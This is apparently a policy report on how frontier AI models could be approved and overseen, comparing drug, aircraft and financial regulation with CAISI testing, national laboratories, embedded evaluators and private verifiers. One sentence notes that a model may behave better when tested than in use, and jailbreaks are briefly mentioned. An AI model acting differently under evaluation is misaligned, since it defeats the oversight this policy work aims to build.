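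The company making the risky decisions may not be the one that trained the model. Suppose a start-up builds a medical chatbot on another company's model and chooses its own filters. The regulator might want to require approval for the chatbot, but the start-up knows less about the model than the developer does and has less money to test it. Carpenter and Ezell add that AI has no mature equivalent of the doctors and lawsuits that constrain how a drug is used after it is sold.

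A drug that fails its trials goes unused and poses little danger, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it. This raises the question of whether approval should come before training.

### Harms that trials can count

Drug reviewers know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often this causes injury and what happens to the patients. A subfield studies the damage cancer drugs do to the heart. Trials are also large enough to put an upper limit on a risk. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, reviewers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000.

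AI regulators have no such record to draw on. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In the kind the economist Frank Knight described, people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. In the other, which may apply to AI, the list itself is incomplete. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Their example is the stress testing of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which never included a severe enough fall in house prices.

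Running more tests does not solve this by itself. A tester can ask a model a million questions, far more than any drug trial has patients. But a trial's patients broadly resemble the people who will take the drug, while a tester asks only the questions they thought of, and an attacker will search for others. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

A model can also harm people who never used it. A drug mostly injures the person who takes it, who has usually accepted the risk in the hope of getting better. A model could help a user break into a hospital's computers or plan the release of a pathogen, and the victims would have had no say. They might also live in another country, so a strict regulator in Washington offers limited protection against a model released under looser rules elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI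 than for drugs. They see some hope in the history of drug regulation, where Europe moved toward stricter American standards when many would have expected a race to the bottom.

### Companies and tests that a regulator can see

Drug trials are difficult to hide because they involve hospitals, ethics boards, statisticians and often public funders. Selling an unapproved drug widely is also difficult, since doctors would have to prescribe it and insurers would have to pay for it. Even so, the FDA struggles to get what it wants from companies after it approves their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 pieces of further research. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another eight for review. A company has much less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, so promises to test an AI model after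 release deserve some suspicion.

An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without any outsider knowing, and it can leave unfavorable results out of its application for approval. Training is easier to detect. The largest models need huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, which chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers can see. Training also costs so much that only a few companies can compete at the frontier. In this respect AI resembles the drug industry fairly well, at least for now.

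Carpenter and Ezell end with two main obstacles to drug-style approval: the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think the second may matter most. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting. The United States also started with lighter rules for drugs, under a 1906 law that let officials act against bad products only after they were on sale.

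That history is less reassuring than it sounds. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for an AI approval agency, recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill company checked a liquid form of an antibacterial drug for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The liquid contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the worst AI risks materialize, the world may not be able to apply the lesson.

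### Gates between the stages of development

*Certified Safe* presents a more hopeful view of approval regulation. Its main model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements, the manufacturer builds a prototype, and tests show whether it meets each one. Frontier developers all go through roughly the same stages, from design to training, testing and release. A regulator could therefore require approval after each stage without making companies reorganize their work.

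The company would first report how much computation it plans to use for training. It would need authorization to start any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Its application would describe the model, the training schedule, the security of the data center and the abilities it expected the model to have at several points during training. The company would test saved versions of the model as training progressed. If they proved much more capable than predicted, the regulator could demand tighter security or pause the work.

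The company and the government would write the requirements for release while the model was still being trained. The company would then run the agreed tests, and government staff with full access to the model would repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones. The approval document would list the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment would be illegal.

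This design addresses several of Carpenter and Ezell's concerns. The computation threshold identifies the product before it exists, and requiring approval before training addresses the risk of theft. With few applicants, reviewers could spend time on each one.

No one has a list of requirements for AI models that would justify calling a model safe once it had passed every item. Aircraft do have specific requirements. One FAA rule requires a twin-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent at a certain stage of takeoff, and another requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes. *Certified Safe* classes creating such a list for AI as a "deep" challenge, along with proving that a model meets the requirements, setting the threshold and limiting delay.

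The number of companies may be harder to manage than the blueprint suggests. It treats this as a "shallow" challenge because training costs so much. By its own figures, training a model with the abilities expected at the threshold cost more than $150 million in 2024, but the forecast it cites puts the cost at $1 million by 2028, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. A regulator that left the threshold alone would soon have to deal with many small companies. If it raised the threshold, it would stop reviewing models as capable as those it had once thought dangerous enough to examine.

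### What it would mean for a general-purpose model to be effective

A drug has to be effective as well as safe, but effectiveness has received less attention for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) uses a literature review and interviews with 20 experts to compare general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It notes that the FDA judges whether a product does what its manufacturer claims, usually in a narrow setting. The report's invented example is software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to draw blood. The developer runs trials at 15 sites with 50 patients each, hoping to show 98 percent accuracy and shorter waiting times. The software can clearly pass or fail this trial, but it is hard to imagine a similar one for an assistant that writes code, drafts contracts and discusses medical symptoms.

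One solution is to judge claims about specific uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a gate for the underlying model and, in high-risk fields, another for each application. A health regulator could then ask for a study of how well a system allocates doctors' time according to patients' symptoms. Effectiveness has a clear meaning there because the use is known. But the underlying model would still be reviewed mainly for its dangers.

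*Certified Safe* would have the whole approval process certify safety and security but not usefulness. This is a bigger departure from drug approval than it may appear, because the FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute applies the same reasoning to software that controls a patient's oxygen. The software could perform slightly worse than a professional and still be worth having if it freed up staff and reached more people. A reviewer who considers only harms cannot weigh them against such benefits, and has a reason to refuse anything uncertain.

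Refusing to approve a model would block its harmless uses along with the dangerous ones, whereas the FDA can reject a drug for one disease and approve it for another. Neil Chilson makes this objection in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which lists uses from reading scans to finding software flaws. To weigh all these uses, a reviewer would have to forecast effects across much of the economy.

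A reviewer could more easily measure how much danger and benefit a model adds to what people can already get from models on the market. But each model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and those increases could add up. Medical devices have a similar problem. The FDA clears many of them because they resemble earlier ones, and the Ada Lovelace Institute describes how successive generations can drift away from the use the agency originally approved.

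Until better standards exist, the institute would base approval on disclosure and exploratory evidence, then add firmer thresholds as regulators learn. The AI Now Institute also values approval as a source of leverage, saying in its 2024 report on the FDA, in a line quoted in *Certified Safe*, that control over market entry gives the agency "a big stick". Companies that need permission have a reason to produce information that no one could otherwise get from them.

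The thalidomide case suggests that a regulator without a settled standard could still refuse a product, since Frances Kelsey held up the drug without proving that it was dangerous. An AI reviewer could likewise refuse a model because its developer had not tested for an obvious danger, but it would have more trouble refusing one whose developer had run every test anyone could think of.

### Which changes should reopen approval

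The FDA already has rules for changes to approved drugs, which it sorts by how much they could affect the product. A major change, such as a new formula, needs approval before the company sells the altered drug. For many moderate changes, the company must give 30 days' notice, during which the FDA can object. The company can make certain other moderate changes, such as strengthening a warning on the label, as soon as the FDA receives the paperwork. It lists minor changes in an annual report.

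Suppose a regulator approves an AI model as a programming assistant. In the approved version, it works for up to an hour at a time on files the user supplies. Over the following year, the developer wants to make five changes:

| Change to the model | Closest drug equivalent | FDA treatment of the equivalent | Reasonable treatment of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter on biology questions | Stronger warning | Change at once and notify | Notify, with tests afterwards |
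| Moving it to different chips | Manufacturing change | Depends on the risk to quality | Notify, after checking that its behavior is unchanged |
| Fine-tuning for better programming | New formula | Approval first | Repeat the tests for dangerous abilities before release |
| Letting it work for a week | Higher dose | Approval first | Approval first if it exceeds the tested limit |
| Access to email, payments and the web | New use | Approval first | Approval first if it allows new kinds of harm |

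Running a model for longer doesn't change its parameters, but a model that fails at a task in an hour may succeed in a week. A regulator that reopened approval only when the parameters changed would miss this difference. Drug labels avoid this problem by specifying a dose. An AI approval could similarly specify a maximum running time, a list of permitted tools and a limit on computation per task.

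Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Training a model to write better programs may also make it better at breaking into computers, so the tests have to cover abilities the developer was not trying to improve. *Certified Safe* would require repeating a large sample of the original tests if a company fine-tuned a model during the review. Once the model was on sale, the company could fix a safety problem if it notified the regulator, which would then have some of the tests repeated while people kept using the model. That seems sensible for safety fixes, since a long review would leave the flaw in place.

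Medical software offers the closest precedent. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without new approval, though a new use still needs approval. This works well when the effect of an update is easy to measure, such as accuracy on a fixed set of scans. For a general-purpose model, the plan would need limits on dangerous abilities as well as targets for useful ones. The regulator should also compare each update with the version it originally approved, because small changes can add up to a large one.

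People outside the company can also change what a model can do. Customers can connect it to their own tools, and researchers may discover a way of prompting it that makes it much more capable. Doctors can likewise prescribe a drug for a use the FDA never approved, but no published technique makes every existing pill stronger. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes retesting approved models periodically with the best methods available at the time.

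The regulator's workload depends largely on which model changes need approval. If five companies each make one such change a month, the regulator gets 60 applications a year. The FDA aims to review manufacturing changes that need prior approval within four months. At that speed, about 20 applications would be open at any time, compared with two or three if reviews took two weeks. The claim that a regulator would have only a few models to examine depends on treating most updates as routine.

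### What a review would cost in time

Chilson writes in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". He contrasts this with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. Those years include laboratory research and human trials, so they are not a measure of FDA review. The agency's review times are much shorter but still look bad for AI:

| Length of review | Share of a 10-month life | Share of a 15-month life |
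|---|---|---|
| 12 months (FDA median, standard) | All of it | 80% |
| 10 months (FDA target, standard) | All of it | 67% |
| 6 weeks | 14% | 9% |
| 2 weeks | 5% | 3% |

A 12-month review takes up about 8 percent of the 12 years a drug would otherwise be sold before cheaper copies arrived. An AI review of roughly four to six weeks would take up a similar share of a model's life.

The table assumes that a model becomes outdated on a fixed date, however late it goes on sale. That is true if competitors can release new models without waiting. If every company faces the same review, each model's replacement is late as well. With a new model every 12 months and a 10-month review, each one would still have 12 months on the market, but the public would always be using technology 10 months older than it would be without the review. Companies would lose less than the table implies, and more of the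 harm would fall on users.

Users waiting for a new AI model could keep using the last one, though, unlike a patient waiting for the first treatment for a disease. They would miss only the new model's improvements, for as long as the delay lasted. That loss could be small for someone drafting letters and large for a hospital that needs a newly discovered security flaw fixed. Chilson has a stronger case where foreign rivals are free to release their models, because American companies would then lose customers as well as time.

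Supporters of approval have several ways to shorten the wait, such as starting the review early. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the company plan the tests during training and that the company submit results as they come in. If six weeks of a ten-week review are done before the model is finished, the review delays release by four weeks. Starting early can't remove the whole wait, because the most important tests need the finished model and a late round of training could make earlier results unreliable.

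Reviews can also become faster with practice. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 in 2022. Computer tests take far less time than clinical trials, so an AI regulator could plausibly review models much faster than that. But it would need enough staff, and the FDA's experience with deadlines shows that rushed reviews can let worse products through.

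Staged release is another way to reduce the harm from delay, because it gives some people access before the review ends. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to a clinical trial and suggests starting with a small group, such as vetted researchers. Chilson, who opposes pre-approval, also thinks it reasonable for cybersecurity defenders to get powerful new tools early. They can then repair weaknesses before attackers have the same model. Early access is less informative about misuse, because vetted researchers are unlikely to behave as criminals would.

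These methods don't address Chilson's other objections. Even if the review is short, large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups or university laboratories. He also argues that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech looks like prior restraint, government censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

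If models change too quickly to approve one by one, the government could supervise the companies that build them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply special rules to companies based more on characteristics such as very large spending on AI research and development than on the computation used to train a particular model. Developers can now improve a model by training it further or letting it work longer, so the size of the original training run is a poor guide to risk.

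Company-level rules avoid much of the difficulty of defining the product. A regulator would not have to decide whether this month's update was a new model, because the company's duties would continue whatever it released. The rules could also cover security, the treatment of whistleblowers and the company's internal use of its models. A company's annual spending is easier to check than the abilities of an unfinished model.

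Banking shows what this kind of supervision can require. Carpenter and Ezell report that American bank regulators follow hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter, and that government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. AI developers disclose far less. Even with all this information, supervisors can miss a danger, as the stress tests before 2008 showed.

To decide whether a company's precautions are adequate, an examiner still needs evidence of what its models can do and how well the safeguards work. A careful company with excellent procedures can still train a dangerous model by accident. The rules might also miss a small company that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model, because it spends too little to be covered.

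Supervising a company also changes how a regulator can refuse a model. If the regulator can only fine the company or revoke its license, it may hesitate to act against one bad model, because revoking the license could shut down services that millions of people use. Rules that require only disclosure give it no way to stop a release. A company-level system could include the power to block a specific model, but the regulator would then need a product review to decide when to use it.

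The FDA inspects factories and checks the quality of companies' records, and it separately decides whether each drug may go on sale. An AI regulator could divide its work the same way. A company with a good record and an approved testing process could release routine updates without prior approval. It would need permission to release a new model, to give a model tools the regulator had not examined, or to let it run for longer than the regulator had examined. This would greatly reduce the number of reviews, but the regulator would still need reliable measures of dangerous abilities to judge which updates were routine.

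## A national AI laboratory: staff, money and independence

A regulator needs people who can measure what a model can do, whether it approves models one by one or supervises the companies. Most of those people work for the companies that build the models. A national laboratory would bring some of them into public service. In the strongest version of the idea, the laboratory would examine every frontier model before release, and experts insulated from corporate pressure could reject it. Each published plan includes part of this, but most leave out the power to reject a model.

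### The published plans

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) comes closest to the idea of insulated experts, though it proposes a network of institutes instead of one laboratory. Universities or nonprofits would house the institutes, and governments and philanthropies would fund them, so that they would not depend on AI companies for money or computers. They would test models before and after release, publish their methods and results, and look beyond national security to subjects such as data privacy. Hatheway cites the FDA's rules for clinical trials as a precedent. But the institutes' only power would be to publish, so a company could still release its model after a bad report.

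The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center run by a university or nonprofit under a long-term government contract, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Commerce Department would set the goals, and the operator would hire staff without having to follow civil service rules. The staff would develop ways to measure models and look for security flaws, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A small version of the center would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The plan compares a large version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

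This laboratory would advise the Commerce Department but have no authority over model releases. It would also help promote American AI exports, which is in tension with looking for dangers in the same products. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also proposes enlarging CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office. The office would have 80 to 150 technical staff, hired as government employees under fast-track rules. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence brief. The plan leaves legal powers, such as subpoenas and required access to models,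 for the White House to study later.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the center-left think tank Third Way, goes further. It proposes a mandatory review of whether a model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Any block would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. CAISI could run the review, with at least $100 million a year, or the government could license private verifiers. Sexton says the aim isn't to give the government a "standing veto", because the White House already has one in practice. The government could still veto a release under the plan, but it would have to follow published procedures.

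| Plan | Who employs the testers | Who pays | Access to models | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatheway's network | Universities and nonprofits | Government and philanthropies | By agreement | No |
| National AI Laboratory | A contractor, such as a university | Congress | By agreement | No |
| Enlarged CAISI | The Commerce Department | Congress, perhaps with help from a foundation | By agreement at first | No |
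| Third Way's review, run by CAISI | The Commerce Department | Congress | Required | Yes |

The Energy Department's national laboratories, most of them run by contractors, already have experience with secrets and dangerous materials. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they help write a common hazard scale for AI, along with the government's standards institute and its defense, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require certain safeguards, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle pathogens. People outside the national laboratories would apply the scale to particular models, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

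A mandatory review can also give the reviewer little power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. Drug reviewers worked under a similar deadline in 1960, but Frances Kelsey could restart the review period by finding the thalidomide application incomplete.

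### Running the tests instead of judging them

Unlike the FDA, a national laboratory would run its own tests, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how that agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The agency can buy its test cars from a dealer, but a laboratory can't buy a model that isn't on sale yet, so it depends on the developer's goodwill unless the law requires access.

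A government could more easily afford to test AI models than drugs. No agency could pay for large patient trials of every new drug, but testing a model takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train it. The plan for an enlarged CAISI cites an estimate that a secure testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, about 1 to 3 percent of the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models in 2024.

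A government laboratory can also run tests that companies can't. To find out whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, the testers have to know those secrets. The laboratory could keep its test questions private too, so that developers couldn't train a model to answer them.

The drawback is that the burden of proof can shift from the company to the laboratory. Even if the laboratory runs out of time to finish its tests, the company can tell customers that government experts examined the model and found nothing. Officials who had certified a model as safe would also have some reason to play down later signs that their tests had missed something.

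Combining the laboratory's tests with the FDA's approach would avoid much of this. The developer would have to submit a full set of results. The laboratory would repeat some of the tests, as in *Certified Safe*, and add secret ones of its own. To check the laboratory's own work, the federation's plan for CAISI includes an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office after three years and a study of its technical rigor by the National Academies.

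### Pay, budgets and the next job

According to the federation's laboratory plan, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The cap was about $195,000 in 2025, so these salaries are roughly $400,000 and $1 million. Fifty senior researchers at $1 million each would use up half of the $100 million that Third Way wants for CAISI.

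Making the laboratory a contractor removes the legal cap on pay but doesn't provide the money for higher salaries. The Software Engineering Institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which has to cover buildings, equipment and administration as well as pay. A laboratory with the same budget could hire at industry rates only if it had far fewer employees.

The federation is betting that some researchers will accept less money in return for the freedom to choose important problems and publish their findings. It notes that many senior people in industry have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, but even the enlarged CAISI would need only 80 to 150 technical staff, so a small minority of the field would be enough.

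Keeping these people independent may be harder than hiring them. FDA reviewers also leave for industry, but they can choose among hundreds of drug companies. People who test frontier models have only a handful of potential employers working on the same systems, and the laboratory examines all of them. Barring staff from joining those companies for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it would also put off many applicants. According to the laboratory plan, some top researchers also hold equity in private AI companies, which complicates hiring them. Shares in a private company are often hard to sell.

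Both the proposed laboratory and the enlarged CAISI would get most of their money from Congress, so they would depend on Congress rather than on the industry. CAISI's funding has been small and insecure, and a new laboratory could lose its staff after a single year of deep budget cuts. The plan for enlarging CAISI therefore calls for a five-year authorization and a dedicated budget line.

User fees like the FDA's would be steadier, but the AI industry has very few companies to charge. If five companies shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, a minor cost to any of them, but the laboratory would lose a fifth of its budget if one stopped paying. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations suggests a compromise in which companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators' results could be compared, and institutions with a record of public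 service, such as RAND, would do the evaluations. It adds that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

Private companies also own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gets computing credits from the companies it works with. A public laboratory could buy its own chips, but some tests require a copy of the model's parameters, and a laboratory that holds those becomes a target for foreign spies. The plan for CAISI calls for a facility with no outside network connection, built to withstand attacks by other governments. According to the plan, neither the companies nor existing data centers are that secure, and CAISI could not safely hold a model without such a facility.

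Recent research centers of this type have taken about 18 months to set up after they were first announced. Critics of licensing put a model's commercial life at 10 to 15 months. If they are right, most of the models on sale when the laboratory was announced would be obsolete by the time it opened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

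OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These terms go further on access than the federation's plans for a government laboratory, which rely on the companies' cooperation and don't describe placing staff inside them. An evaluator who works alongside a company's researchers can see how they use a model before release, and may hear about failed tests that a summary would leave out. The right to publish matters too, because a critical report can embarrass the company even if it can't stop a release.

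But a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. AI companies chose these evaluators, agreed to the terms and could decline to renew the agreements. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The redactions are a particular weakness, since readers can't judge whether a missing passage was a trade secret or the most worrying finding. The agreed scope is another, because evaluators may find a problem they have no right to investigate. METR also appears on both lists, so much of the outside scrutiny of two rival companies depends on one nonprofit staying on good terms with both.

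The arrangements do show that deep access is practical, since two of the leading companies have now given it to outsiders despite long-standing and reasonable worries about secrecy and security. A law could make that access permanent, let the government choose the evaluators and limit redactions to real security risks, but these changes would not give the evaluators the power to refuse a release.

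### What the president controls

Congress used to protect regulators from the president by putting them under boards whose members the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for most similar agencies.

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025 without alleging misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he was entitled to, and overruled a 1935 precedent. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. In the Court's view, the Constitution gives that power to the president, so the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it.

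An agency that could forbid a company to release a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power too. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve by a vote of only 5 to 4 (Morgan Lewis, 2026). It relied on a tradition that goes back to the first national banks, and a new AI regulator would have no such history.

The Court left more room for bodies that don't regulate anyone. It contrasted the power to enforce the law with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and said that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. Morgan Lewis reads this as suggesting that agencies with more limited functions may be treated differently. A laboratory that only tested models and published reports might therefore be able to keep a director protected from removal, but one that could refuse a release probably could not. Giving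 the laboratory the power to refuse releases would therefore weaken its claim to independence.

Even the limited version is uncertain, because the passage the Court cites concerns investigations that help Congress legislate. A laboratory inside the Commerce Department whose findings led directly to a ban might not qualify. Congress could instead put the laboratory in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office. The laboratory would then report its findings to Congress and the public, and an executive official would make the decision. The president could still push that official to approve a dangerous model, but the laboratory's finding would be on record. Similarly, when the FDA approved Aduhelm despite its advisers' vote against it, the vote gave hospitals and insurers a reason to distrust the approval.

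If a contractor such as a university ran the laboratory, the staff would have some protection of another kind, because the president can't directly fire a university's employees. But the Commerce Department would choose the laboratory's tasks and could let the contract lapse, and the federation's plan mentions complaints that the Energy Department has micromanaged its laboratories. Government officials would also have to keep the power to refuse a license, because federal contracting rules reserve the approval of licenses for them.

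The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other steps Congress can take: requiring Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders, setting procedures the agency must follow, setting a quorum, or requiring a supermajority for decisions. All of these could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

The effect of a president's power to fire board members would depend on what happens to a model when the board can't decide. Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to approve a model. The president could fire the two members from the other party, but the remaining three could not then approve anything. If the law instead required four votes to block a model, the same firings would let every model through. A voting rule can therefore stop a president from forcing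 an approval only if models stay off the market until the board agrees to release them. That requirement would also let a president stop all releases by leaving seats empty.

CAISI has no such protections. ABC News reports that CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the office had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By then the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

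A White House official said the move was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people also think being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the office might change or bury its findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence that it has, but outsiders can't check because the office has stopped publishing.

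Critics of White House control argue that a review can't win trust if outsiders can't tell why a model passed or failed. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. The companies that had read it were big ones, and open-source developers were mostly left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the administration to publish it. Sexton makes a related complaint about June, when the government forced the suspension of an Anthropic model after a warning from another company, not a systematic evaluation. A rival model with similar abilities faced no such order. When officials later lifted the restrictions, they did not explain why or describe any changes that had made the model safe.

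A regulator under the president can work, since the FDA has always been one. The Supreme Court also argues that voters know whom to blame when the president is in control. But the FDA has a published legal standard of evidence, career scientists who write recommendations, and outside advisers who vote in public. When political appointees overrule the staff, there is usually a written record. An AI regulator run from the White House under unpublished rules would have none of these safeguards, so even a sound refusal to approve a model could look like a favor to a competitor.

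### Private verifiers and a FINRA for AI

Some reformers would rather have private organizations do the testing. The government would license these independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check models or a developer's safety practices. IVOs could pay market salaries and hire quickly. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a law requiring such checks would create a market for them, and that engineers, auditors and eventually insurers would build expertise outside the AI companies.

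The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a supporter of IVOs, says that a verifier would run a "crash test" of the product as well as check whether the company had kept its promises. CAISI would decide how much risk is acceptable, working with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. This separates the standard from the testing, but the president's appointees could still loosen the standard without changing the verifiers.

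Sexton thinks IVOs might protect against political interference but lists several weaknesses. Private firms would find it harder to get classified information, and because AI companies would pay them, they could become rubber stamps. Under the main bill in Congress, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would only report it, and the secretary of commerce, whom the president can fire at will, would decide whether to act.

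There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report, and that changing it can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment there in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

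The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Companies now either test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. A clearinghouse would accredit evaluators, help fund them and assign them to companies. Gujarat had many auditors and a pollution limit anyone could check, whereas AI has few qualified evaluators and no agreed limit. Random assignment would still remove the most obvious incentive, which is to please a client to keep the contract.

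The industry appears to prefer a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Stockbrokers fund FINRA, and nearly all have to join it. It examines and fines them and can bar them from the business, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version for AI in July 2026. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

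Such a body could start quickly, because the companies would supply the money, computing and access, and it could hire at industry salaries. Its main weakness is that it would have few large members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can dominate it. Three or four companies would pay for most of an AI body and would probably choose many of its experts, and each could threaten to leave. They might also use its standards against smaller competitors. In a blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI itself says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and calls for institutions able to evaluate frontier AI.

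The law gives FINRA its power to exclude firms, and the government supervises how FINRA uses it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to refuse a release would probably need similar supervision. The president can't fire FINRA's chief executive, but after *Slaughter* can probably fire the SEC commissioners who oversee FINRA.

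## What government testers can establish before a model is released

A reviewer's decisions can only be as good as its tests, whether it is a federal laboratory, a private verifier or an industry body. The United States, through CAISI, and the United Kingdom, through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already test frontier models before release. Neither office can refuse a release, but their work shows roughly what officials can learn about a model beforehand.

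### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. No law requires companies to submit their models, and Sexton points out that a company can withdraw at any time. The office announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

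The agreements let CAISI examine a model before release and again afterwards. Developers often hand over a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, because testers would learn little about whether a model could write attack software if it refused to try. Results from that version don't show how well the released version's safeguards work, so the safeguards need separate tests.

Specialists from other parts of the government take part through a task force called TRAINS, which concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Its members come from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details, so outsiders can't tell how long CAISI gets with a model or what it may publish.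 Since June 2026, the government has also had a voluntary, classified process for testing cyber abilities. Under it, the government can ask for up to 30 days with the most capable models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

CAISI's budget is $15 million, less than 1 percent of what the FDA spent on reviewing human drugs in fiscal year 2025. At the FDA's average cost of about $340,000 per staff-year, $15 million would pay for roughly 44 people, and CAISI also has to buy computing and compete with AI companies for staff. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, published an estimate that the office needs at least $84 million a year.

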